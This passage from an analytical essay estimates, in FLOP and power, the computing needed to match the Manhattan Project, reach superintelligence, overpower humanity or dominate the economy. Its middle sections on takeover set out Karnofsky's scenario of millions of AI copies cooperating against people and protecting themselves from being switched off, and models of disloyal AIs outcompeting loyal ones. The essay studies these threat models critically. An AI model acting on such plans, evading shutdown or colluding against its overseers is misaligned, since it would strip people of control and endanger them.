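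| The whole workforce at its peak | 125,000 | 375,000 | 1.2e28 | 4.5 months |

Uncertainty about how much computation a brain does matters more than uncertainty about the number of researchers. A gigawatt of computing would take an hour and a half to match the thinking of 6,000 researchers if a brain does 1e13 FLOP/s, and 1.8 years if it does 1e17. At 1e17 FLOP/s, matching the whole workforce would take 38 years, but that counts every worker as a researcher, including truck drivers and cooks. With 10,000 researchers, the same pessimistic estimate for the brain gives three years, which is as long as the project itself took.

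The central estimate of 6e26 FLOP is close to what Epoch AI thinks xAI used to train Grok 4. At the Landauer limit for 8-bit arithmetic, that much computation would take about 5 kilowatt-hours, less than an American home typically uses in a day. No physical limit on computing comes close to preventing a machine from doing this much thinking.

### What the conversion leaves out

The figure of 6.6 days counts every hour of the year, but physicists, unlike a brain-equivalent, don't work around the clock. Working ten hours a day, six days a week, comes to about 3,100 of the year's 8,760 hours. Counting only those hours would cut the figure to about 2.3 days.

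A more serious problem is that a brain's worth of computing power is not enough to make a physicist. Most Americans had as much of it as Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, but could not have done his job. Atomic Archive mentions shortages of personnel, "particularly of physicists", and the Manhattan District often paid scientists more than it thought justified because the project could not succeed without them. Their skill came from long training. At 1e15 FLOP/s, thirty years of learning takes 1e24 FLOP, so educating 6,000 researchers took 6e27 FLOP, ten times as much as their work on the bomb. An AI developer would have to train a good enough AI physicist only once and could then copy it, but until someone does, a gigawatt of chips cannot replace Los Alamos.

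The project also relied on earlier science. The US Department of Energy's history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), starts with the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 and the electron in 1897. The neutron followed in 1932, and nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom that makes a bomb possible, at the end of 1938. If 1,000 physicists worked on these questions for forty years (a guess), that is 40,000 person-years, or 1.3e27 FLOP. Including them would roughly triple the central estimate, which is still a small change compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computation. But much of their work was building apparatus and running experiments, which FLOP don't measure.

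More or better thinking would have helped at times, though. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading experimental physicist of the time, said that talk of harnessing atomic power was "moonshine". Enrico Fermi split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and nobody worked out what had happened for more than four years.

The estimated time on one gigawatt assumes that a million minds can work usefully in parallel. Where each calculation depended on the last, extra minds would have saved little time, though faster ones would have helped.

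### How much earlier could the bomb have come?

Physicists in the United States heard about fission in January 1939, three and a half years before the army began the bomb project. The government spent about $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, an amount the bomb project spent every six days in 1944. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) attributes the weak support partly to how little scientists knew about the physics. Wellerstein adds that the country's leading scientific administrators doubted that the effort was worth the money and people it would take.

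Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb needed far less enriched uranium than others had assumed, and their work did much to change others' minds. A British committee adopted their conclusions and sent its report to Washington in 1941. The Americans took little notice until a British emissary, Mark Oliphant, visited that summer to find out why. Better reasoning in 1939 could therefore have saved a lot of time without requiring thousands of people.

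More accurate reasoning might also have led to no bomb at all. Frisch and Peierls underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, and German scientists made better predictions. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb was feasible but would take too long and cost too much. Wellerstein thinks the United States could easily have decided the same.

Some questions could not be answered by thought alone. Gosling explains that a bomb depended on whether uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. Physicists could not test this without enriched samples.

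After August 1942 the schedule depended largely on the factories. A group at Berkeley had begun organised calculations that spring, nearly a year before Los Alamos opened, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021). By April 1943 lectures at Los Alamos had outlined the principles of both types of bomb the project eventually built. But substantial amounts of enriched uranium and plutonium began to reach the laboratory only in late 1944 and 1945, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944, after more than a year of construction.

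The simpler bomb fired one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. Los Alamos was confident enough in this design to use it without a full test, and didn't have enough enriched uranium for a test anyway. Finishing the design faster would not have produced a usable bomb sooner, because the uranium would not have been ready.

Plutonium caused more difficulty. In the summer of 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope (a variant of the element) that would set off the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Better theorists might have suspected the problem sooner, but the earlier samples, made in particle accelerators, didn't show it. Even if implosion had been ready a year earlier, the bomb would still have needed plutonium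 from the Hanford reactors.

The project's forecasts also suggest that production determined how soon the bombs were ready. In December 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory was operating, the administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected six bombs by the first half of 1945. The project had three by that summer.

Unlimited thinking could, however, have improved the factories themselves. The project built several kinds of plant because nobody knew which would work. Hanford took about a fifth of the money and made the plutonium for two of the three bombs exploded in 1945, while Oak Ridge took three fifths and supplied the uranium for the other. If planners had known in 1942 that implosion would work, they could have skipped most of Oak Ridge. The project also gave up on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas. German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union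 perfected centrifuges after the war, and the machines later replaced the Oak Ridge methods because they use far less electricity. An AI might have found a good centrifuge design in 1942, but engineers would still have had to build rotors and test them by spinning them until they broke.

As a rough guess, unlimited thinking that arrived in August 1942 might have brought the atomic bomb forward by several months, or perhaps a year if it led to simpler plants. If it had arrived in January 1939 and persuaded the government at once, the experiments might have taken another year or so and construction about three more. That would put the bomb in 1943, two years early, which is an enormous lead in a world war, though most of it would have come from the government deciding sooner.

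Faster construction on the Manhattan Project would have required more labour and steel, not just a better plan. In 1943 the project was already using an estimated half or more of the army's construction labour and steel. Wellerstein calls it plausible that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was its most indispensable person, largely because he could overcome military and civilian resistance to get these resources. An equally persuasive AI could have obtained them too, but only by taking them from other work.

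### Why the lead lasted four years

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Its spies had supplied detailed information from the Manhattan Project, and Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, so Soviet scientists began with much of the thinking already done, but they still needed four years. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project involved about 600,000 people, which is more than worked on the American project but a similar share of the country's population.

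This is good evidence that ideas were not the main obstacle. It isn't conclusive, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union and a project can employ more people than it needs. The episode also shows that a lead in ideas gives little protection. The United States put perhaps 18,000 person-years into research, and a few spies passed many of the results to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union still had to build its own factories, which took most of the four years.

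The nuclear monopoly also did not let the United States dominate the world. The country had very few bombs at first and didn't try to conquer its rivals with them, so it is uncertain whether it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A country can be the only one with a devastating weapon and still lack enough of them, the aircraft to deliver them, or the will to rule everyone else.

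### Codes, radar and conquest

Wartime codebreaking came closer to being an advantage gained by thinking alone. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, employed around 9,000 people by early 1945. If it had employed that many for three years, their work would come to about 8.5e26 FLOP, or ten days of computing on a gigawatt of power. Most of the staff were clerks and machine operators, and electromechanical machines did much of the searching, so this is one case where computing could have directly replaced people.

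Even codebreakers needed more than their own reasoning. Radio operators had to intercept the messages, and captured codebooks sometimes mattered more than cleverness. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines, which multiplied the possible settings by 26, and Bletchley could not read most of that traffic for ten months. Codebooks taken from a sinking submarine helped it read the messages again, and faster machines later overcame the increase in settings. The Allies also needed ships and aircraft to act on the decoded messages and sink submarines.

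Radar required a similar amount of research. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) names it alongside the bomb as one of the major projects to come out of America's wartime research committee. The main American laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak, fewer than the bomb's estimated research staff. Germany had radar too, but the Allies led in sets that worked at shorter wavelengths. The Germans recovered one of these from a crashed British bomber in early 1943. The lead was useful while it lasted because factories had built thousands of working sets.

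People who think a small advantage is enough often point to the Spanish conquests. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* cites the conquistadors as a group that used relatively small advantages in science, technology and strategic planning to dominate others, without any difference in brain size or structure. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521. Five hundred people thinking for two and a half years comes to 4e25 FLOP, which a gigawatt site could do in 11 hours.

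That number is almost meaningless, because the soldiers brought ships, steel, guns and horses, which were the product of centuries of other people's work. They also had help. The Aztecs drove them out of the capital in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them. Cortés came back with tens of thousands of local allies, chiefly from Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs. In the meantime smallpox had swept through the city and killed the emperor.

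The example supports the argument only to the extent that these causes can be credited to intelligence. The epidemic was luck for Cortés. The alliance was partly luck, because the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, but finding and exploiting such a division takes strategic skill, and a capable AI might be good at it. The conquest therefore shows that a small group can defeat an empire in favourable circumstances, but it is poor evidence that a small advantage in technology or planning would have been enough without those circumstances.

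### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

The same conversion can quantify superintelligence. In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues use the word for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task people care about. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would have to beat them reliably and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

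The comparison specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a comparison with "humans" alone would shift over time. In the extreme case, a group of experts could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, but ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

Taking "tens of thousands" as 30,000:

1. The experts put in 300,000 person-years, about 17 times the estimated research effort of the Manhattan Project.
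2. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, this comes to about 1e28 FLOP.
3. Doing it in one year takes 3e20 FLOP/s, or 300,000 brain-equivalents.
4. On 2026 hardware, they would draw 300 megawatts.

Depending on the estimate of the brain's computation, such a system would need between 3 megawatts and 30 gigawatts. At the central estimate, the AI chips that existed in March 2026 could have supported more than 60 such systems at once. At 1e17 FLOP/s per brain, the same chips would have supplied only about two thirds of the computation one system needs. The best possible CMOS chips would need only about 60 kilowatts at the central estimate and 6 megawatts at the high one, so the limits of CMOS would not prevent reaching this level of computation.

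Besides enough computing, the system would need to be as good as an expert in every field, and its copies would need to divide up the work at least as well as the imagined group. Real projects coordinate much less well than that. To maintain secrecy, Groves kept the Manhattan Project's workers from learning about one another's jobs, so some of the 18,000 person-years probably went to problems that someone else had already solved. An AI without these barriers might need less computing than the conversion would give.

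The speed requirement is harder to meet when a task includes physical work. A tenth of the Manhattan Project's schedule is about three and a half months, and no amount of thinking would have built Hanford in that time with 1940s equipment. The bar makes more sense for the intellectual part of a task, such as designing the bomb and the plants. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of people would not improve its performance. They think this could be a much higher bar, because people may be able to accomplish far more with an AI's help. This definition doesn't correspond to any particular number of people, so it can't be converted into FLOP.

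## How much computing would a takeover need?

The simplest estimate is the number of human-level AIs needed to overpower people who had no AI on their side.

### Enough copies to rival humanity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this argument on the blog Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumes that each AI can do what a skilled person working remotely can do, and that the AIs for some reason cooperate against people. The hardware that trained the first human-level model could then run a great many copies of it:

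1. Training takes 1e30 FLOP, an estimate based on Cotra's report.
2. Running one copy takes 1e14 FLOP/s.
3. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 1e30 / 1e14 = 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. It could equally run about 300 million copies for one year.

That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and do research that makes it possible to run more of them, which could bring their number into the billions. He argues that a population of that size with human skills would threaten civilisation even if no copy were smarter than a person.

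The table repeats the calculation for a leading training run of 2026.

| Case | Training FLOP | FLOP/s for each copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 1e30 | 1e14 | 320 million |
| 2026 run, central brain estimate | 1e27 | 1e15 | 32,000 |
| 2026 run, low brain estimate | 1e27 | 1e13 | 3.2 million |
| 2026 run, high brain estimate | 1e27 | 1e17 | 320 |
| 2026 run, model the size of GPT-5 | 1e27 | 8e11 to 5e12 | 6 to 38 million |

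The last row uses figures from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. It also estimates that a person's thinking amounts to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 a second. If a model of that size could do everything a person can, it would need hundreds of times less computing than the central estimate for the brain.

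The same analysis estimates that OpenAI's hardware for running models could do the work of 7 million people, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million, but only on tasks that AI can already do. Dividing the hardware's speed by 1e15 FLOP/s gives about 100,000 brain-equivalents. Epoch AI describes the difference between the two estimates as 500-fold, though its figures give 70-fold. A brain-equivalent also works three eight-hour shifts a day, which reduces the difference to about 20-fold.

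By the central estimate, 32,000 copies would match the staff of a large company. All the AI chips in the world in March 2026 amounted to only 20 million brain-equivalents, so the world's 8 billion human brains had 400 times as much computing power (4 to 40,000 times across the range). If the supply of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will match them in about five years. That growth may not last, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Better software could make up for slower growth in hardware. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

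The physical limits of computing would not prevent AI from reaching this size. Eight billion brain-equivalents would need about 1.7 gigawatts on the best possible CMOS chips, or 170 gigawatts using the high estimate of the brain's computation.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch the computers off would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself. He calls his scenarios for this speculative, so this part of his argument has much less support than the arithmetic.

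### Faster or better minds

A takeover might not need many AIs if, as *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues, they were far superior to people in just one or two respects, such as speed. If the work of one neural spike took 1,000 transistor switches in a row, a machine running at a billion switches a second could do the work of a million successive spikes each second. It could then think 10,000 times as fast as a brain whose neurons fire 100 times a second, or 1,000 times as fast if they fire 1,000 times a second.

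This argument concerns how fast a mind could run, not how much hardware it would need. At the working figures, one mind running at 10,000 times human speed would need 1e19 FLOP/s and 10 megawatts, and would do 27 years of thinking in a day. The memory bottleneck would also stop current GPUs from running a brain-sized network that fast.

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a mind think better, as opposed to faster. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) offers a rough estimate, measuring ability in standard deviations (SD) above the human average. Someone at 2 SD is in the top 2 or 3 per cent. In the board game Go, ten times as much computing raised the strength of DeepMind's AlphaZero program by perhaps 2 to 4 SD. The commenter concludes that going from a skilled player (2 SD) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 SD) takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

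For AI in general, the commenter expects a gain of only about 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase in computing once AIs match top humans. At that rate, the same climb would take about 40,000 times as much computing. If a run of 1e27 FLOP produced a model at a skilled human level, the superhuman model would need 4e31 FLOP. All the AI chips of March 2026 would take about 65 years to do that. The best possible CMOS chips could do it in about three months on one gigawatt of power.

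The AI would also have to be better than people at something that matters in the contest. Chess programs have played far better than people for decades without gaining any power. Being better at strategy or at developing technology would be more useful, but the Spanish conquests are only weak evidence that a small advantage in these is enough.

### Could a gaming PC be enough?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training compute as GPT-4 and that superintelligence will need far more. Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms might inform AI, expects both to need far less. He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never become superintelligent. He thinks a later kind of AI that learns more like the brain might need only about one gaming GPU, even for training.

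In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as capable as John von Neumann, after a few years of work on making the algorithm efficient. He adapts Carlsmith's method:

1. Between 1e13 and 1e14 spikes reach the brain's synapses each second.
2. Each takes about one FLOP, so the total is at most 1e14 FLOP/s.
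3. Software that ran the brain's algorithm directly, without imitating neurons, might need 100 times less.
4. The gaming PC's graphics card performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, so it is probably fast enough.

Byrnes gives no derivation for the factor of 100, but illustrates the idea with software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. Ordinary 25-megahertz PCs could run its games well enough in the 1990s, while a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run one on a 3,000-megahertz machine.

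Memory is the weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes. After a reader reminded him of people who have reportedly memorised thousands of books, he felt more comfortable with 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network would need 1,000 GPUs, assuming that the machine has to store every synapse.

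Byrnes expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's roughly 2e25 FLOP is 2e22, which ten H100s could perform in about three weeks. The same ten chips could run only about 100 copies of the AI at 1e14 FLOP/s each, so such a project would not have the large population of copies that Karnofsky describes. Karnofsky's ratio of training compute to the compute for running one copy for a year is several hundred million, whereas a person's first 20 years of learning take only about 20 times as much computing as one year of adult work. A small project's AI could still become numerous if it gained access to the world's AI chips, which could run about 200 million copies.

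Critics doubt that the first such AI would need so little computing. The commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient and to run on large clusters first. The commenter therefore thinks someone would automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Byrnes replies that something specific would have to slow progress down, and he can't see what it would be. He guesses that going from an unimpressive early version to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. The commenter answers that language models took many years to develop, even though a short guide could explain how they work.

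Past progress in software gives mixed evidence. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a model that now takes 1e27 FLOP to train would take 2e22 FLOP in eight to ten years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the requirement may fall tenfold or more each year, but that changing the assumptions can alter some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

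Small computers may have gained much less from better software. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023, a period in which software reportedly became 22,000 times as efficient. At small scale, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. This makes it less likely that steady improvement will bring today's methods to a gaming PC, but we can infer little from it about a completely different method. The brain suggests that a very efficient method exists, but it doesn't suggest that anyone will find it soon. Byrnes himself guesses that it will take 5 to 25 years.

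### When both sides have AI

Karnofsky's comparison with the human population gives a fixed threshold only if people have no AI on their side. If they do, an attacker needs more computing whenever the defenders get more.

Consider two sides with equally good software but different amounts of hardware. A common economic model of contests, named after Gordon Tullock, gives the stronger side's chance of winning as

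p = r^m / (r^m + 1).

Here r is the ratio of the two sides' computing, and m measures the returns to thinking. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its computing. If m is lower, extra thinking adds little to that chance, and if it is higher, even a small lead in computing raises it a lot.

| Ratio of computing | m = 0.25 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 67% | 89% |
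| 10 | 64% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 76% | 99% | over 99.99% |

A twofold lead in computing with high returns gives a bigger advantage than a hundredfold lead with low returns. Nobody has measured m for a contest between AIs, so no one can predict the winner from chip counts alone.

In a race to complete a decisive research project, the lead can instead be measured in time. If the work divides perfectly among copies, a month's work for the stronger side takes the weaker side two months with a twofold lead, ten months with a tenfold lead, and more than eight years with a hundredfold lead. If both sides then need three years for construction, the stronger side finishes in 37 months. The weaker side finishes nine months later if the lead is tenfold, but only one month later if it is twofold.

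The stronger side could also use its computing to train a better model. At the commenter's rate of 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase, a twofold lead in training compute adds 0.36 SD, which would be hard to notice in a person. A hundredfold lead adds 2.4 SD, about the difference between an average person and someone in the top 1 per cent.

Actual ratios today are mostly at the lower end of the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, slightly more than Google DeepMind and 2.8 times as many as SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10 to 15 per cent. An AI that controlled all of OpenAI's computing would face six to nine times as much elsewhere. Its chance of winning would be 10 to 15 per cent if m is 1, and below 1 per cent if m is 3.

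These chances depend on three further assumptions:

- **Attack and defence are equally hard.** If defence takes ten times as much thinking, an attacker with a tenth of the defenders' computing has an even chance.
- **The defenders' AIs are loyal.** Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries is no protection if their AIs cooperate with one another against people. Suppose ten developers have equal computing. One disloyal AI faces odds of nine to one, but if nine are disloyal, those odds are in their favour.
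- **Both sides have similar software.** An algorithm 50,000 times as efficient would make ten H100s worth 500,000, still less than a third of OpenAI's total. However, the comparison fails if the new AI can do things that the older ones can't do with any amount of computing.

Byrnes expects such a jump in ability. Weaker AIs may have taken every opportunity they can find to gain money or influence, but a much stronger AI would find ones they had missed. He therefore doubts that deploying weaker AIs widely would keep a stronger one from gaining a decisive advantage. If progress is more gradual, as the commenter expects, defenders will have time to acquire similar AI and the attacker will need a larger share of the world's computing.

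A fixed threshold may still exist for mass destruction. Byrnes argues that whether an AI could cause it depends on the AI's absolute capabilities, because larger and better-equipped defenders may fail to coordinate or never try to prepare.

### Power without intelligence, and the reverse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but are far more powerful because of their technology. Similarly, an AI's power depends on the resources and permissions it has, so people can limit its power without limiting its intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences, and doubt that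 it will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

In a simple model, a side's strength is C^a × R^(1 − a), where C is the amount of thinking it does, R is its physical and institutional resources, and a is the importance of thinking. The table shows how much more thinking an AI would need to match opponents with more resources.

| Importance of thinking, a | Opponents have 1,000 times the resources | Opponents have 10 times the resources |
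|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 1 billion times | 1,000 times |

If thinking is relatively unimportant, an AI with few resources would need an implausibly large lead. If it has no resources at all, no amount of thinking helps.

The main reply is that AI's resources will not stay small. Karnofsky expects companies to put AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, so AIs would get access without having to fight for it. He compares AIs without bodies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet, and he thinks we should worry about them too. Intelligence can also bring in resources, since skilled work earns money and research produces technology. But physical work can still take a long time, as building the atomic bomb did, even for a government with plenty of skilled people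 and resources.

There is some evidence that people adopt AI before it is reliable. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted praise of Hitler after an update. Its developer took it down briefly, and when it returned, people went back to asking it factual questions. But an AI that answers questions online has much less power than one that runs an electrical grid or an army, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect more caution.

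The argument is strongest while people keep AI's access narrow. As access widens, a takeover requires a smaller lead in thinking, even if the AI itself doesn't improve. In the table's middle row, reducing the opponents' advantage in resources from 1,000 to 10 lowers the required lead by a factor of 100.

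## How much computing would economic dominance need?

Economic dominance, meaning more than 99 per cent of world output, probably needs more computing than automating research or overpowering rivals. Researchers have to discover something only once, but an economy has to produce food, transport and medical care every day. Ten thousand brain-equivalents would match the research staff of a large Manhattan Project, while matching the world's workforce would take close to a billion. This order isn't certain, because a takeover against rivals with equally good AI could require most of the world's chips, and AI researchers might invent machines that do most work with very little computing.

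### The world's stock of AI computing

The world's AI chips in March 2026 amounted to about 20 million brain-equivalents, or 2e22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by peak 8-bit speed. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the same chips could do 4e22 8-bit operations a second. Not all of them were running. Epoch AI estimates that a fifth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet in use if installation takes three months, and two fifths if it takes six.

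A brain-equivalent running day and night counts as 4.4 full-time employees, so the March stock of chips corresponds to 88 million employees. That is about two thirds of the 135 million full-time workers that *Counting AGIs* gives for the United States in 2024. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, about 40 times as many as the chips could match. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports, it would match the human workforce in about four years.

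Counting agents instead of brains gives a much larger workforce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips could be supplied with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, since this memory is the component that currently limits chip production. It then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once. Using today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

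These are hours of work that current models can do. If models of today's size could eventually do everything a person does, a billion of them might need only a few gigawatts.

### A billion workers

The central estimate for the brain gives a more cautious figure:

1. A billion brain-equivalents perform 1e9 × 1e15 = 1e24 FLOP/s.
2. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, this takes 1e12 watts, or one terawatt.
3. If delivered efficiency rose 200 times, about as much as the best possible CMOS chip would improve on the H100, it would take 5 gigawatts.

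| FLOP/s for each brain | Total FLOP/s | Hardware of 2026 | 200 times as efficient | Landauer limit, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 10 GW | 50 MW | 330 W |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 1 TW | 5 GW | 33 kW |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 100 TW | 500 GW | 3.3 MW |

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. That puts average world electricity use at about 3.2 terawatts, so one terawatt would be nearly a third of the total and 21 times what data centres used. Ostrovsky reports that American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts, a tenth of a terawatt, by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Five gigawatts, by contrast, is less than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States.

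The chips would be as hard to supply as the power. A billion brain-equivalents need a billion H100-equivalents, 50 times the March 2026 stock. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach a billion by about 2030, but growth that fast has required spending to rise by about 70 per cent a year. Four more years of such increases would take annual investment from about $1 trillion to more than $8 trillion, or 7 per cent of present world output. Epoch AI doubts that spending can rise so far unless AI first speeds up the economy. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year and each dollar bought 30 per cent more computing every year, the stock would take about nine years to reach a billion, even if no chips wore out.

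At the Landauer limit, the same billion would use 33 kilowatts, about as much as 27 American homes. Thermodynamics is therefore not an obstacle, though a shortage of power stations or chip factories could be.

Economic dominance is the only threshold at which the CMOS ceiling might matter. A billion brain-equivalents would match the human workforce, but to make 99 per cent of world output, AI would have to produce 99 times as much as people do. If human output stayed at today's level and AI workers were no more productive than people, that would take about 79 billion brain-equivalents. They would need 79 terawatts on present hardware, four times the world's energy supply, or about 400 gigawatts with the 200-fold improvement. If a brain does 1e17 FLOP/s, even the improved chips would need 40 terawatts, twice the present energy supply.

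Physical production would probably run short of energy before computing did. The world uses about 20 terawatts, or 5,700 watts per worker, mostly for heating, transport and industry. An AI working one worker's hours would add an average of about 230 watts for computing. If output grew a hundredfold and each unit took as much energy as now, the economy would need 2,000 terawatts, and computing would use only a few per cent of that. AI would have to make production use far less energy per unit or build an enormous number of solar panels.

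### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose an economy needs many tasks in fixed proportions, and AI can do half of them in unlimited amounts at no cost. If the workers it replaces don't move to the other tasks, output doesn't rise, because those tasks still limit it. If they do move, twice as many people do each remaining task and output doubles.

Some tasks can partly replace others, so fixed proportions are too strict. With σ, the elasticity of substitution, below 1, automating a share a of the tasks raises output by a factor of

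(1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ)).

This assumes that AI's share of the work is free and unlimited and that the displaced workers move.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed proportions, nobody moves | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The United States makes roughly a quarter of the world's output. To reach 99 per cent, its economy would have to grow about 300-fold relative to the rest of the world. In this model, AI would have to do 94 per cent of tasks if σ is 0.5 and 99.7 per cent if the proportions are fixed. If AI did a smaller share, no number of chips would be enough.

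The list of remaining tasks would soon shrink. Genewein and colleagues point out that work which still needs people would become an economic bottleneck, increasing the pressure to automate it. Wages in those jobs would rise, and a company that automated one would make a lot of money. This incentive works for tasks that are merely difficult for AI, but less well where the law requires a person or customers want one, as they might for a priest or a nanny.

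*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, accounts for both bottleneck tasks and investment. Spending on chips and software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. With its standard settings, the model projects trillions of dollars of investment in AI and economic growth of around 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. The result depends on how much computing full automation takes and how easily one task can substitute for another, and nobody has measured either. The model also assumes that investment is set to maximise people's consumption over time, but nervous investors don't behave that way.

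Growth of 30 per cent a year would transform the world within a decade, but it is slow for one country trying to outgrow the others. If the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, the leader would take almost 25 years to increase the size of its economy relative to theirs by a factor of 300.

### From directing people to building robots

Much of the work AI can't yet do is physical. Forethought's researchers describe how AI might take over this work in an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines at an accelerating pace. They expect this explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and go more slowly, because robots improve more slowly than AI software and factories take time to build.

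At first, AI would direct human labour. Forethought estimates that good instructions could make manual workers about twice as productive, based on studies in which people three standard deviations above average produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. Better management could triple the output of organisations, and people who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. Giving each of the world's 3.5 billion workers a brain-equivalent as a supervisor during working hours would take about 800 million brain-equivalents, so this stage alone could need most of a terawatt on present hardware. One AI could probably supervise several people, which would reduce the power needed.

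A tenfold increase seems optimistic without new equipment. Twice as many builders need twice as many tools, and better management can't make an excavator dig ten times as fast. Some of the difference between good and bad firms comes from their machinery. Forethought allows for this by assuming that AI improves firms by two standard deviations rather than three, but the combined estimate remains a guess.

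In the next stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Forethought estimates that the output of existing factories could double the number of robots in roughly a year, whereas the most recent doubling of the world's stock took six years. The estimate is based on American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new factories and machines, the stock of buildings and equipment would have doubled in about two years. Forethought shortens this to roughly a year because better management by AI might make doubling two to four times as fast.

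Robots would also become cheaper as factories made more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. At three doublings, the middle of that range, each doubling takes about 20 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the twelfth takes about a month, and all twelve take about four and a half years.

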